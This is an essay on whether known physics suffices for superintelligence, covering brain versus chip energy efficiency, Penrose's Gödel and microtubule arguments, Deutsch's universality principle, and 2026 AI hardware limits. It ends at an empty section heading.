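Childbirth limited the size of the human brain, and the food a hunter-gatherer could get limited its energy use. A computer can fill a warehouse and draw as much power as its owners are willing to buy, and AI Impacts counts both differences as reasons to expect that machines could surpass people.

The brain's parts are also slow. Neurons fire a few hundred times per second at most, while a computer's clock can run at two billion cycles per second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals travel along the fastest axons at about 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine with optical links could be hundreds of kilometres wide and still pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

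Neurons fire on average at far below their maximum rate, apparently because firing takes a lot of energy. A brain whose neurons fired a hundred times more often would need much more food. The same trade-off would not apply to a machine with a larger power supply, though its owners would have to pay for the electricity and remove the heat.

None of this means the brain is badly designed for its circumstances. An albatross uses very little energy per kilometre, while a jet uses much more but crosses the Atlantic in a few hours. Similarly, a machine could use more energy per thought than a brain and still think faster.

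### Running a brain faster

In *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that engineers should be able to run a brain a million times faster. He wrote that a neuron releases about a million times as much heat per synaptic operation as the thermodynamic minimum for a one-bit operation. If each synaptic operation used only that minimum energy, a machine could do a million times as many on the same power. At that speed, it would complete a year of thought in about 32 seconds. He said this would not require reversible or quantum computing.

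His starting figure is plausible. A million times the Landauer limit is 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, so 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second would use about 3 watts, well within the brain's 20. The signals would have to travel at 100 million metres per second, a third of the speed of light, which physics allows. He also assumes, less plausibly, that an operation using as little energy as a one-bit erasure could replace a synaptic operation. If a synapse does the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, as some models suggest, even ten erasures per operation would reduce the speed-up to 100,000 at the same power.

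Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made a more cautious argument on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their figure of 10,000 is based on existing transistors and assumes that imitating one neural spike takes 1,000 switches in a row. They chose 1,000 as a generous allowance for a spike whose strength changes repeatedly along its path, with each change depending on the one before.

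The argument concerns the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and assumes enough hardware to do everything else in parallel. Each neuron would need its own circuitry, perhaps hundreds of transistors just to record its state. Ordinary chips save space by using the same circuits for many neurons in turn, but if each circuit had to serve 10,000 neurons, the whole advantage would be gone. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that the simplest version of such a machine, with its rules fixed in the wiring, could not learn.

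They give no figure for power, but it is easy to calculate for a brain-equivalent of 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second under different assumptions about energy efficiency:

| Speed-up | At the brain's own efficiency (20 watts per brain-equivalent) | At 1,000 watts per brain-equivalent | At the Landauer limit, with 1,000 erasures per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 times | 200 kilowatts | 10 megawatts | 29 watts |
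| 1,000,000 times | 20 megawatts | 1 gigawatt | 2.9 kilowatts |

A large power station produces a gigawatt, so people could supply one machine with enough power for either speed-up, even if it were 50 times less efficient than the brain. Yudkowsky's argument depends on near-perfect efficiency only because he kept the machine's power at the brain's level.

### The case that the brain is already efficient

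Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that Yudkowsky's million-fold margin does not exist. He holds that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency that an irreversible computer of its size could reach. All ordinary chips are irreversible. He gives three main reasons.

The first concerns errors. A bit needs an energy barrier to keep it in place, and random thermal motion sometimes carries it over. The chance of this is about

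e^(−E/kT)

where E is the height of the barrier. With a barrier of 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, which is about six times the Landauer limit, a switch at room temperature fails about one time in fifty. With a barrier ten times higher it fails less than once in 10¹⁶ times. An ordinary switch turns all this energy into heat whenever it changes, so Cannell puts the real cost of a reliable bit at about 50 times the Landauer limit.

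The second reason is that a synapse does much more than flip a bit. Cannell treats it as an analogue multiplier, which represents numbers by the size of a current instead of by ones and zeros. If N charged particles carry the current, their number varies randomly by around √N, so the device can distinguish only about √N levels. Telling apart the 256 levels of an 8-bit number takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and estimates about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication, hundreds of thousands of times the Landauer limit. The brain would need 0.1 to 1 watt to perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications per second.

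Cannell models a wire as a row of cells about a nanometre long, each using energy to pass a bit to the next, as a switch would. Reliable signalling then takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometre. The brain has roughly a million kilometres of fibres, so sending ten bits per second along each of them would take about one watt. Measurements of the wires in computer chips give a similar energy per bit per nanometre, which Cannell takes as strong support for his model.

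Cannell and Yudkowsky largely agree on how much energy the brain uses. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle estimated how far a nerve signal travels between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross at most 100 synapses in a row and probably travel about 100 millimetres, which gives one synapse per millimetre. Merkle's figure for the energy of a spike, which Cannell cites, is 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre. That is nearly two million times the Landauer limit, in line with Yudkowsky's estimate, but only about twice the limit per nanometre, because a millimetre is a million nanometres. Whether the brain looks wasteful or almost perfect depends on whether physics requires a signal to use that minimum energy again for every nanometre it travels.

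### The rebuttal and Cannell's reply

Critics on the forum LessWrong replied that it does not. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, because moving a bit does not erase it. In a metal wire, they added, neighbouring nanometres are always at practically the same voltage, so they do not hold separate bits. The energy is lost in charging and discharging the wire, and it is

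½CV²

where C is the wire's capacitance, or how much charge it holds per volt, and V is the voltage. A typical capacitance is about 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre. At one volt, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per nanometre, close to Cannell's figure. At a tenth of a volt it gives a hundred times less, which is below the Landauer limit per nanometre and therefore impossible if each nanometre had to erase a bit. Cannell's model may match real chips simply because they run at about one volt.

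The critics also questioned how much energy reliability requires. A carefully designed device can recover most of the energy that holds a bit in place, losing little more than the Landauer limit as heat. A machine can also multiply digitally instead of in analogue form. A digital device that discarded only its two 8-bit inputs would erase 16 bits, which would take about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or 20,000 times less than Cannell's synapse.

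Cannell replied that recovering the energy of a bit is a form of reversible computing, which he had excluded from the start, though he accepts that such computers might eventually be more efficient than the brain. Optical signals also lose very little energy as they travel, but their wavelength is too long for the shortest connections on a chip, and he considers superconducting wires impractical for now. He dismissed the figure for digital multiplication because a real multiplier has thousands of switches and many more segments of wire between them.

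Cannell is right about the multiplier. A circuit that erased only 16 bits would have to avoid erasing anything at its internal gates, so it would be largely reversible. With 1,000 erasures per operation and Cannell's own allowance for reliability, each operation would use about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules before wiring, which is six times less than his figure for a synapse, instead of 20,000 times less. On the wires, the critics have the better argument, because they rely on the capacitor formula, which is standard physics, while his model of a wire as a row of cells is not. But a lower voltage saves energy only if the switches at each end can work with it, and ordinary transistors become slow and unreliable at voltages well above any limit set by the wires.

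Cannell and his critics still disagree about how much computation a synapse does. One critic observed that each spike sends thousands of molecules across the gap at a synapse and thousands of ions through the membrane, and that the cell then has to pump them all back. He found it incredible that such a process could be close to any limit. Cannell answered that a synapse needs that many particles to be precise, and that artificial neural networks also seem to need about 8 bits per connection while they learn. Other critics objected that this measures how much computation it takes to imitate a synapse, and that thinking might need much less. Nobody can settle this without knowing which features of a synapse matter for thought.

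The other open question is whether engineers can make low-loss wiring and switches small and cheap enough to use throughout a computer. The answer matters much less to the known-physics claim than to the idea Cannell was arguing against, that an AI could quickly become vastly more capable by redesigning itself. If he is right about energy, a brain running a million times faster would need roughly the 20 megawatts in the first column of the table. He warned that this much power would make something the size of a brain hotter than the surface of the Sun, but his calculation assumed that it could lose heat only by radiation. A machine could use flowing coolant and spread its parts over a building, though this would require longer wires.

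### From human-level to superhuman

The brain is strong evidence that human-level machines are possible, since it shows that ordinary matter can produce human-level intelligence on very little power. The evidence for machines far beyond that level is indirect, because no example exists and the argument has to extrapolate from the brain's limits.

Speed and numbers are the easiest to extrapolate. Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work. To do that work in one year, as the definition of superintelligence roughly requires, a machine would need the computing power of 100,000 brains. This would take 2 megawatts at the brain's efficiency, or 100 megawatts at 1,000 watts per brain. If engineers could build one machine that matched a good expert, they could reach this output by copying it and running it faster.

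Doing as much work as the experts would not guarantee that the copies outperform them. The copies would have to coordinate at least as well as people do, and if they all came from one original, they might all make the same mistakes. Some problems also require experiments that take the same amount of time however fast the experimenter thinks.

The human brain is stronger evidence that more or faster thinking is possible than that better thinking is. The best evidence for better thinking is the difference between people. John von Neumann made major contributions to mathematics, physics and computing with a brain that presumably used about as much power as anyone else's, so the typical brain achieves well below what is possible with 20 watts. Cannell attributes such differences partly to experience and training, though, and even von Neumann was not better than everyone else at everything. No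 person has ever outperformed ten thousand experts across all fields, so we cannot learn from the brain what kind of thinking that would take.

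## Whether human thought depends on undiscovered physics

The brain is evidence that known physics is enough for superintelligence only if the brain works by known physics. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that it does not. He used a theorem in logic to argue that mathematicians can do something no computer can, and proposed that protein tubes inside neurons make this possible.

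### From Gödel's theorem to the mind

A formal system is a fixed list of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the system cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that this statement is true and therefore are not machines, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*. Penrose revived the argument and added new versions.

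He restricts it to statements that some computation never stops. For example, a program could look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Nobody has proved that it would run for ever. A version of Gödel's reasoning that owes much to Alan Turing shows that no reliable method can settle every question of this kind:

1. Number all the programs that take one number as input. Write C(q, n) for program q running on input n.
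2. Suppose A is a reliable method for showing that programs never stop. Given q and n, A stops only if C(q, n) runs for ever.
3. Give A the same number twice. A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the numbered programs. Call it program k, so that A(n, n) is the same computation as C(k, n).
4. Now let n be k. A(k, k) is the same computation as C(k, k).
5. If this computation stopped, A would have shown that it never stops, which is a contradiction. It therefore runs for ever, and A cannot show that it does.

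Anyone who knows that A is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, therefore knows that C(k, k) never stops, which A cannot prove. Penrose lets A stand for all the methods of proof that mathematicians can use. Mathematicians trust those methods, so they can see that C(k, k) never stops, which contradicts the assumption that A includes all their methods. He concludes that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm". Adding the missing truth to A does not avoid the contradiction, because the new method has a missing truth of its own.

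### Whether people can know that their reasoning is sound

The standard reply is that people do not know that their own methods of reasoning are reliable. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If human reasoning were such a system, mathematicians could prove only that if their methods are reliable, C(k, k) never stops. A computer can prove that too, since the five steps above are elementary, so the supposed human advantage comes entirely from taking that reliability for granted.

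People also make mistakes. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found an error in it eleven years later. Gödel's theorem places no such limit on an inconsistent system, which can prove anything. Lucas answered that human inconsistencies are slips, which people correct when they notice them. In *Beyond the Doubting of a Shadow*, Penrose (1996) similarly told his critics that his argument concerns what mathematicians can see in principle, and warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, science would collapse with it.

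That warning goes too far, because a fallible program that checks its work and corrects many of its errors could support a great deal of successful science even if no one could guarantee all its conclusions.

The mind might also run a sound algorithm that is too complicated for anyone to recognise as sound. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf made this objection to Lucas in 1967. Gödel had concluded with similar caution in 1951 that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Penrose needs to exclude the second option, but Gödel's theorem does not exclude it.

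Penrose tries to exclude such an algorithm by asking where it could have come from. It would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and those questions had no bearing on our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general capacity for understanding, which is not computational. But selection could equally have favoured a general-purpose learning program, which people later applied to set theory. Penrose also argues that if engineers built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures that produced it and could work out a formal system from them. But knowing how a machine learned does not guarantee that what it learned is true, and he needs a long further argument to remove its errors.

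Penrose concedes that an unknowable algorithm and unsound reasoning are "logical possibilities" and asks whether they are plausible. This makes his case much weaker than the theorem it starts from.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, drew attention to a second argument in Penrose's book, which he found more interesting. Suppose a mathematician wonders whether a system F captures everything people can prove. If it does, F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that F captures human reasoning. The Gödel statement for F′ is then true, but F′ cannot prove it. Yet the mathematician has derived it from that assumption, and F′ could do the same if F captured human reasoning. So F does not capture human reasoning. This argument does not require the mathematician to know that F is the right system, so it would apply even to an algorithm that someone found by accident.

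Chalmers replied that the contradiction comes from the belief that one is sound, which he thinks is contradictory whether or not the mind is a machine. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related objection using the Knower paradox, which concerns the sentence "I do not know that this sentence is true". If I knew it, it would be true, so I would not know it. This proves that I do not know it, so the sentence is true, and because I have proved it, I seem to know it after all. This contradiction arises without assuming that the mind is a machine, so that assumption may not be what causes Penrose's contradiction either.

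Penrose answers by limiting the subject matter. He imagines a believer that announces only whether particular computations stop, and is always right. It can also believe in its own soundness without paradox, because it never announces that belief. Trusting oneself therefore need not be contradictory. But Penrose's believer is right by definition, and mathematicians have no such guarantee.

### From mathematics to the collapse of the quantum state

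If the logical argument did work, no computer could reproduce what mathematicians do. Since mathematicians are physical objects, some physical process in their brains would then have to be impossible to compute. Penrose looks for that process in a gap in quantum theory.

Quantum theory has two rules for how things change. Between measurements, a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being here and being there. This combination changes smoothly according to an equation. When someone measures the particle, only one of the states appears, with a probability the theory predicts. Physicists call this change collapse, and they disagree about whether it is a real event and what triggers it.

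Penrose thinks it is real and that gravity causes it. In general relativity, mass bends spacetime, so an object in two places at once would also involve two shapes of spacetime. He proposes that such a combination is unstable and lasts for roughly

t = ħ/E

where E is a gravitational energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. A single electron could stay in a superposition almost indefinitely, while anything heavy enough to see would collapse at once.

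Even if all this were true, it would not make thought uncomputable. The physicist Lajos Diósi had proposed a very similar model in 1989 in which the outcome of each collapse is random. Randomness would not help a mathematician find proofs that a computer would miss, because a computer can use random numbers too. Penrose therefore adds that the outcome follows a rule that no computer could calculate. He does not specify the rule, and he describes his reasons for expecting one as "admittedly far from conclusive".

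Penrose's own argument also makes the missing theory hard to find. Gödel's reasoning applies even to a computer with an "oracle", a device that always correctly determines whether a program will stop, and to machines with stronger oracles. Penrose accepts that the missing theory must therefore go beyond a whole hierarchy of such machines. But if the argument rules out every kind of machine that anyone can specify, new physics may not solve the problem it was supposed to solve.

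### Microtubules and the tests of the proposal

Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, proposed that the collapse takes place in microtubules, hollow tubes that help cells keep their shape and transport material. Microtubules consist of a protein called tubulin, which can change shape. In their proposal, tubulins in thousands of neurons enter a shared superposition of shapes. When enough mass is involved, the state collapses, and the outcome adjusts the strength of many synapses at once.

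The superposition has to stay intact until then, which is difficult because contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. For a collapse after a tenth of a second, Penrose's formula requires E to be about 10⁻³³ joules. The typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature, kT, is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, four trillion times as much. A molecule that interacts strongly with its surroundings can lose its superposition in roughly ħ/kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. For the superposition to last a tenth of a second in warm, wet tissue, isolation would have to extend this time by a factor of trillions.

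The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions in microtubules would vanish far too quickly to affect thought. Hameroff and colleagues replied that he had modelled a superposition spread over larger distances than their theory needs, and that the material around a microtubule might shield it. They estimated that superpositions would last much longer, but would still need additional shielding to reach the timescale of thinking. Both sides relied on models, not measurements in living neurons, to judge whether the brain could maintain the necessary state.

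Penrose accepted in 1996 that maintaining the superposition in microtubules is a serious biological problem, and that spreading it between neurons is a worse one. Stanley Klein, one of the critics he was answering, also asked what a quantum process could do to a synapse that ordinary chemistry could not. Scientists can explain how synapses change strength without invoking quantum collapse.

Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested Diósi's model of collapse, in which collapses jolt charged particles and make them give off faint radiation. The team put a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays, and did not find the radiation that the simplest version of the model predicts. The result does not rule out versions with an adjustable parameter, or a theory in which collapse produces no radiation. Even a positive result would not have shown that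 brains use collapse or that its outcomes are uncomputable.

Hameroff's main biological evidence comes from anaesthetics, which remove consciousness while much of the brain's activity continues. Some anaesthetics bind to tubulin, and in rats a drug that stabilises microtubules delayed the loss of consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules matter to anaesthesia. But microtubules also carry supplies along every neuron, so a drug that affects them could affect the brain in ordinary ways. To support Penrose, experiments would have to show that working neurons contain a long-lived superposition, that gravity makes it collapse, and that the outcomes follow an uncomputable rule, but no experiment has shown any of these.

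### Deutsch's universal computer

David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes the opposite view of physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985), he proposed as a law of nature that one universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical object on which people could experiment. If so, that computer could simulate a brain, including one doing mathematics.

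Deutsch showed that quantum theory is compatible with this principle. If an object has a finite number of distinguishable states, quantum theory describes each step of its behaviour with a finite table of numbers. A quantum computer can reproduce the step by combining a small set of basic operations. An ordinary computer can calculate every function of whole numbers that a quantum computer can, though it may be much slower. The thermodynamics of black holes suggests that everything inside a finite surface has a finite number of states, but no experiment has confirmed this.

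Deutsch wrote that the question of whether nature obeys the principle "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. In a later talk, Deutsch (2018) said that he had "proved Turing's conjecture from quantum theory". Such a proof applies to the world only where quantum theory is true, and Penrose proposes that quantum theory is wrong about collapse, so the proof cannot refute him. Carroll's argument that physicists already know the particles and forces of everyday life cannot refute Penrose either, because it assumes quantum theory.

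Quantum theory's general rules allow uncomputable behaviour. They permit any change that preserves total probability, including changes defined using an uncomputable function, but nobody has found a force in nature that works this way.

In Deutsch's view, the principle has the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment tests either principle directly, but physicists would abandon either one if a well-tested theory contradicted it. Penrose agrees that whether nature is computable should be judged against well-tested theories, and admits he is at a disadvantage because his own theory "has yet to be discovered". Every well-tested theory so far appears to fit Deutsch's principle, which is good evidence for it but doesn't rule out an exception.

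Deutsch later applied this conclusion to AI in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He argued that artificial general intelligence "must be possible" because a computer with enough time and memory can be programmed to imitate any physical object as closely as one likes. This implies that a suitable program exists, but not that it could run on Earth's resources, which are all that the known-physics claim allows. An ordinary computer would need to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, to represent the full quantum state of just 300 interacting two-state particles. The much lower estimates of the computing needed to match a brain assume that its quantum details do not matter to thought.

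If quantum effects in the brain did matter to thought but followed ordinary quantum theory, the brain would be a kind of quantum computer. Building a machine to match it might be harder than neuroscientists expect, but would still need only known physics. Penrose's view threatens the claim that known physics is enough only because it also changes quantum theory.

### Consciousness and performance

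Penrose largely treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence as synonyms, according to a review of *Shadows of the Mind* in Plus Magazine. Consciousness and intelligence need to be separated here because superintelligence is defined by performance. A machine that outperformed ten thousand experts would qualify even if it felt nothing. The anaesthetic experiments are about consciousness, so even their complete success would not imply a limit on what an unconscious machine can do.

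Chalmers doubts that the proposal explains consciousness either. He argues that it is just as mysterious why a quantum process in a microtubule should produce inner experience as why a computation should. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Horgan asked Deutsch whether a solution to consciousness would involve quantum mechanics, and Deutsch answered "No".

Penrose also makes a claim about performance. He expects that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacks genuine understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that everything a person says in a lifetime is finite, so some program could produce it. Penrose answered that such a program would have to store replies to every question anyone might have asked. He is right that this is hopeless, because there are about 10¹⁴¹ strings of just 100 letters. But a program can work out its replies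 instead of storing them. Genewein and colleagues mention that ordinary computers have already produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs.

Gödel's theorem would also limit a machine's performance only very narrowly. Lucas himself claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A machine could fail to prove the statement that Gödel's method constructs for it and still design better aircraft, cure more diseases and prove more theorems than any group of people. Penrose also needs to show that the same uncomputable process lies behind understanding in general, and the theorem has no bearing on that.

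### If Penrose were right

If understanding did depend on an uncomputable process in the brain, the brain would no longer be evidence that known physics is enough for superintelligence. Known physics would then be enough only if machines could become superintelligent without that kind of understanding.

If human thought depended on undiscovered physics, the broader claim that superintelligence is possible by some means would be easier to defend than the claim that known physics is enough. Deutsch pointed out in 1985 that if an object's behaviour depended on an uncomputable function, people could in principle use the object to compute that function. The brain needs no extreme conditions, so engineers who understood the new physics might build devices that used it, or grow them from living cells.

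Such a device would perform hypercomputation, which means computing functions that no ordinary computer could, however long it ran. Its users could not check every answer, but they could catch some mistakes. For example, if the device predicted that a program would run forever, but the program eventually stopped on an ordinary computer, the theory behind the device would be wrong.

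## Measurements of today's chips and experiments on computing with less energy

The best AI chips of 2026 perform about 7 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per joule by their maker's ratings, and perhaps a fifth of that in real use. If matching the brain takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the brain is more energy-efficient than these chips. The Landauer limit would allow tens of thousands of times more operations per joule than the chips perform. Physicists have erased single bits while releasing only slightly more heat than the limit requires, but nobody has built a large, fast processor that operates close to it.

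### The efficiency of a 2026 AI chip

Rubin is Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, a type of chip that was first designed for graphics and does many arithmetic operations at once. Nvidia rates a site with 40,000 Rubin chips and 100 megawatts of power at 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10¹² per joule. The site's power comes to 2,500 watts per chip. AgentWiki, not a strong source, lists the chip's own power as 1,800 to 2,300 watts, so cooling, networking and everything else would add 9% to 39% to that.

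The same site's ratings at other precisions give very different efficiencies:

| Precision | Rated operations per joule | Watts for 10¹⁵ operations per second, as rated | The same at 20% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² | 625 | 3,100 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² | 140 | 710 |
| 4-bit, training a model | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 71 | 360 |
| 4-bit, running a model | 2 × 10¹³ | 50 | 250 |

A rating is the number of operations the circuits could perform if data always arrived in time, not a measurement of a working program. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also takes the performance figures in its database of more than 180 chips from manufacturers' datasheets, so trends calculated from them are trends in ratings. Lockwood, who keeps detailed notes on data-centre hardware, labels the highest 4-bit figure "sparse", which normally means that it counts operations the chip skips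 because one of the numbers is zero.

The last column of the table uses a figure from Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which estimates that chips use about 20% of their rated capacity in leading training runs and often less than 10% when a finished model answers users. Those runs used older chips, and Rubin may use a larger or smaller share of its capacity. A chip that is mostly waiting draws less than full power, so the values in the last column are probably somewhat too high.

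If each 8-bit operation requires 1,000 bit erasures, the Landauer limit allows 3.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule. The Rubin site falls short of that limit by a factor of 50,000 at its rated performance and 250,000 at 20% use. If each operation requires only ten erasures, both factors are 100 times larger.

If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it gets 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, seven times the site's rated efficiency and about 36 times its efficiency at 20% use. This comparison depends much more on the brain estimate than on the chip. If 10¹³ operations per second are enough to match a brain, the site's rated efficiency is 14 times the brain's, but if it takes 10¹⁷, the brain's efficiency is 700 times the site's rating.

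### Where the energy goes

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a way of building logic from pairs of transistors that switch in opposite directions. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives rough figures for the energy these chips use. A 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Sending one bit across the chip takes 600 femtojoules, and reading one from main memory, which is on separate chips, takes about 5,000. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore takes about 80,000 femtojoules, more than 500 times as much as doing arithmetic with it.

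A chip can avoid most of this energy use by using each number hundreds of times after fetching it from memory. This is possible in training because the chip can process many examples together. But a chatbot produces its reply one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Unless the operator can group many conversations together, the arithmetic circuits are idle most of the time while data arrives from memory. This is one reason chips serving chatbots often run at a small fraction of their rated speed.

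At full speed, the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023, draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, or 700 femtojoules per operation. By the figures above, even at that speed only about a fifth of the energy goes into the arithmetic itself.

Smaller transistors reduce the energy used in switching but do much less to reduce the energy used in wires, because a wire's capacitance per centimetre hardly depends on its width. Ho and colleagues found that this capacitance stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Meanwhile, chips gained more wire and now contain kilometres of it.

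Transistors also leak a little current when they are off. If a chip had the H100's 80 billion transistors but used older designs, leakage would consume 520 watts, which is most of the power the H100 actually draws. Engineers largely fixed this in the 2010s with a transistor whose channel stands up like a fin, which lets the gate shut it off more completely. Ho and colleagues calculate that leakage from 80 billion of these transistors would consume about a hundredth of a watt.

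### How much better ordinary chips could get

Ho and colleagues used these components to estimate the best efficiency that CMOS could ever reach. They assumed 4-bit arithmetic, since AI programs tolerate low precision, and a chip at about room temperature:

1. For each reliable switch, they allowed between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules of heat, roughly 10 to 350 times the Landauer limit.
2. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch in any one operation. That gives a minimum of 30 switches. Control circuits and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000.
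3. Each switch also charges at least one wire. The energy for the wires is CLNV², where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires and V the voltage. They let the capacitance fall to as little as a tenth of today's, the length to 12.5 nanometres from about 240, and the voltage to 0.1 volts from about 0.7.
4. A program drew values at random from all these ranges, added the energy of the switches to that of the wires, and repeated this many times to get a spread of possible limits.

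The centre of that spread is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues divided this by 16 to compare it with the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, because the number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The result, 2.9 × 10¹⁴, is 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so a true limit of 40 or 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would not be surprising.

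By the same rule, the limit at 8 bits is about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. A chip at that level would run the equivalent of a brain on less than one watt, making it more than 20 times as efficient as the brain. It would still be about 300 times less efficient than the Landauer limit allows.

The estimate is probably too optimistic about memory. It includes only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit and leaves out moving data to and from main memory, which now uses a lot of energy. But Ho and colleagues excluded analogue circuits, optical connections, carbon nanotubes, computing inside the memory itself, and circuits that recover their energy. Any of these could beat the limit, which applies only to chips of the present kind.

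Since 2023, chips have achieved little of the possible 207-fold gain in energy efficiency. NVIDIA's figures imply that each Rubin chip performs 4 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. With AgentWiki's power figures, that is 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, 20% to 60% better than the H100. A further gain of 130 to 170 times remains possible. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) lists Meta's MTIA as the most efficient chip on the same measure, rated at 2.1 × 10¹². Rubin is therefore not clearly more efficient at 16 bits than the best chip of two years earlier.

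Most of the recent progress has come from using fewer bits. This is real progress if AI programs work as well with 4-bit numbers, but it does not raise the limit Ho and colleagues calculated, because they already assumed 4 bits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still reports that AI hardware in general is improving by roughly 40% a year. At that rate a 207-fold gain would take about 16 years, and at the rate the 16-bit ratings have improved, it would take much longer.

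### Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware has stalled

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for getting AI models to run on low-precision numbers, thinks the gains are nearly over. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argued that GPUs reached their best performance for the price around 2018 and have since improved only through features that engineers can add only once, such as 16-bit arithmetic, dedicated circuits for multiplying matrices, faster memory, and 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. His own research suggests that going below 4 bits only trades one drawback for another. He expects improvements in connecting chips within racks and data centres to run out in 2026 or 2027.

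Dettmers's physical argument is about moving data. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but a larger memory is necessarily further away, on average, from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Larger caches, which are small memories on the processor chip, already respond more slowly than the smallest ones, even though they use the same technology. Dettmers says a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations per second would be easy to make but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

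He is right that going from 16 bits to 4 is a gain that can happen only once, and Rubin's 16-bit efficiency fits his view that little else has improved. The evidence from prices is more mixed. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* reports that transistor density stopped rising more than a decade ago for buyers who want the best price, although it still grows in the most expensive chips. But Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018 unless one excludes every gain from new features.

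Dan Fu, who leads low-level GPU programming at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. His main point, in Together AI's summary, is that existing chips are mostly idle. If training uses 20% of a chip's capacity, better software could in principle get up to five times as much work from it, or more than ten times if use is below 10%. Fu also expects gains from 4-bit training. He says today's models were trained on old hardware, so nobody has yet seen what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips can produce.

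According to NVIDIA's own figures in *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, a 4-bit format trained a large language model 1.9 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic and tripled peak speed in running models. Converting one finished model to 4 bits changed its test scores by only about one percentage point. Using chips fully and training in 4-bit would together make useful training nearly ten times as fast, which is about the order of magnitude that Fu predicts.

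But these are one-off gains too, and no program uses 100% of a chip's capacity. Part of the idle time comes from the slow movement of data that Dettmers describes. Fu and Dettmers kept to their positions in a debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), but they disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. It is reasonable to expect roughly another factor of ten from current technology, as Fu does, and still doubt, as Dettmers does, that such gains will continue.

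A stall in chip design would not show that superintelligence is "a fantasy", as Dettmers also calls it. If GPUs never improved again, a 100-megawatt site of Rubin GPUs at 20% use would still perform 1.4 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. That equals 140,000 brains if matching one takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is more than the 100,000 needed to do in a year what ten thousand experts do in a decade. A permanent stall would matter much more if matching a brain took 10¹⁷ operations per second, because the site would then equal only 1,400 brains.

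### Erasing one bit in the laboratory

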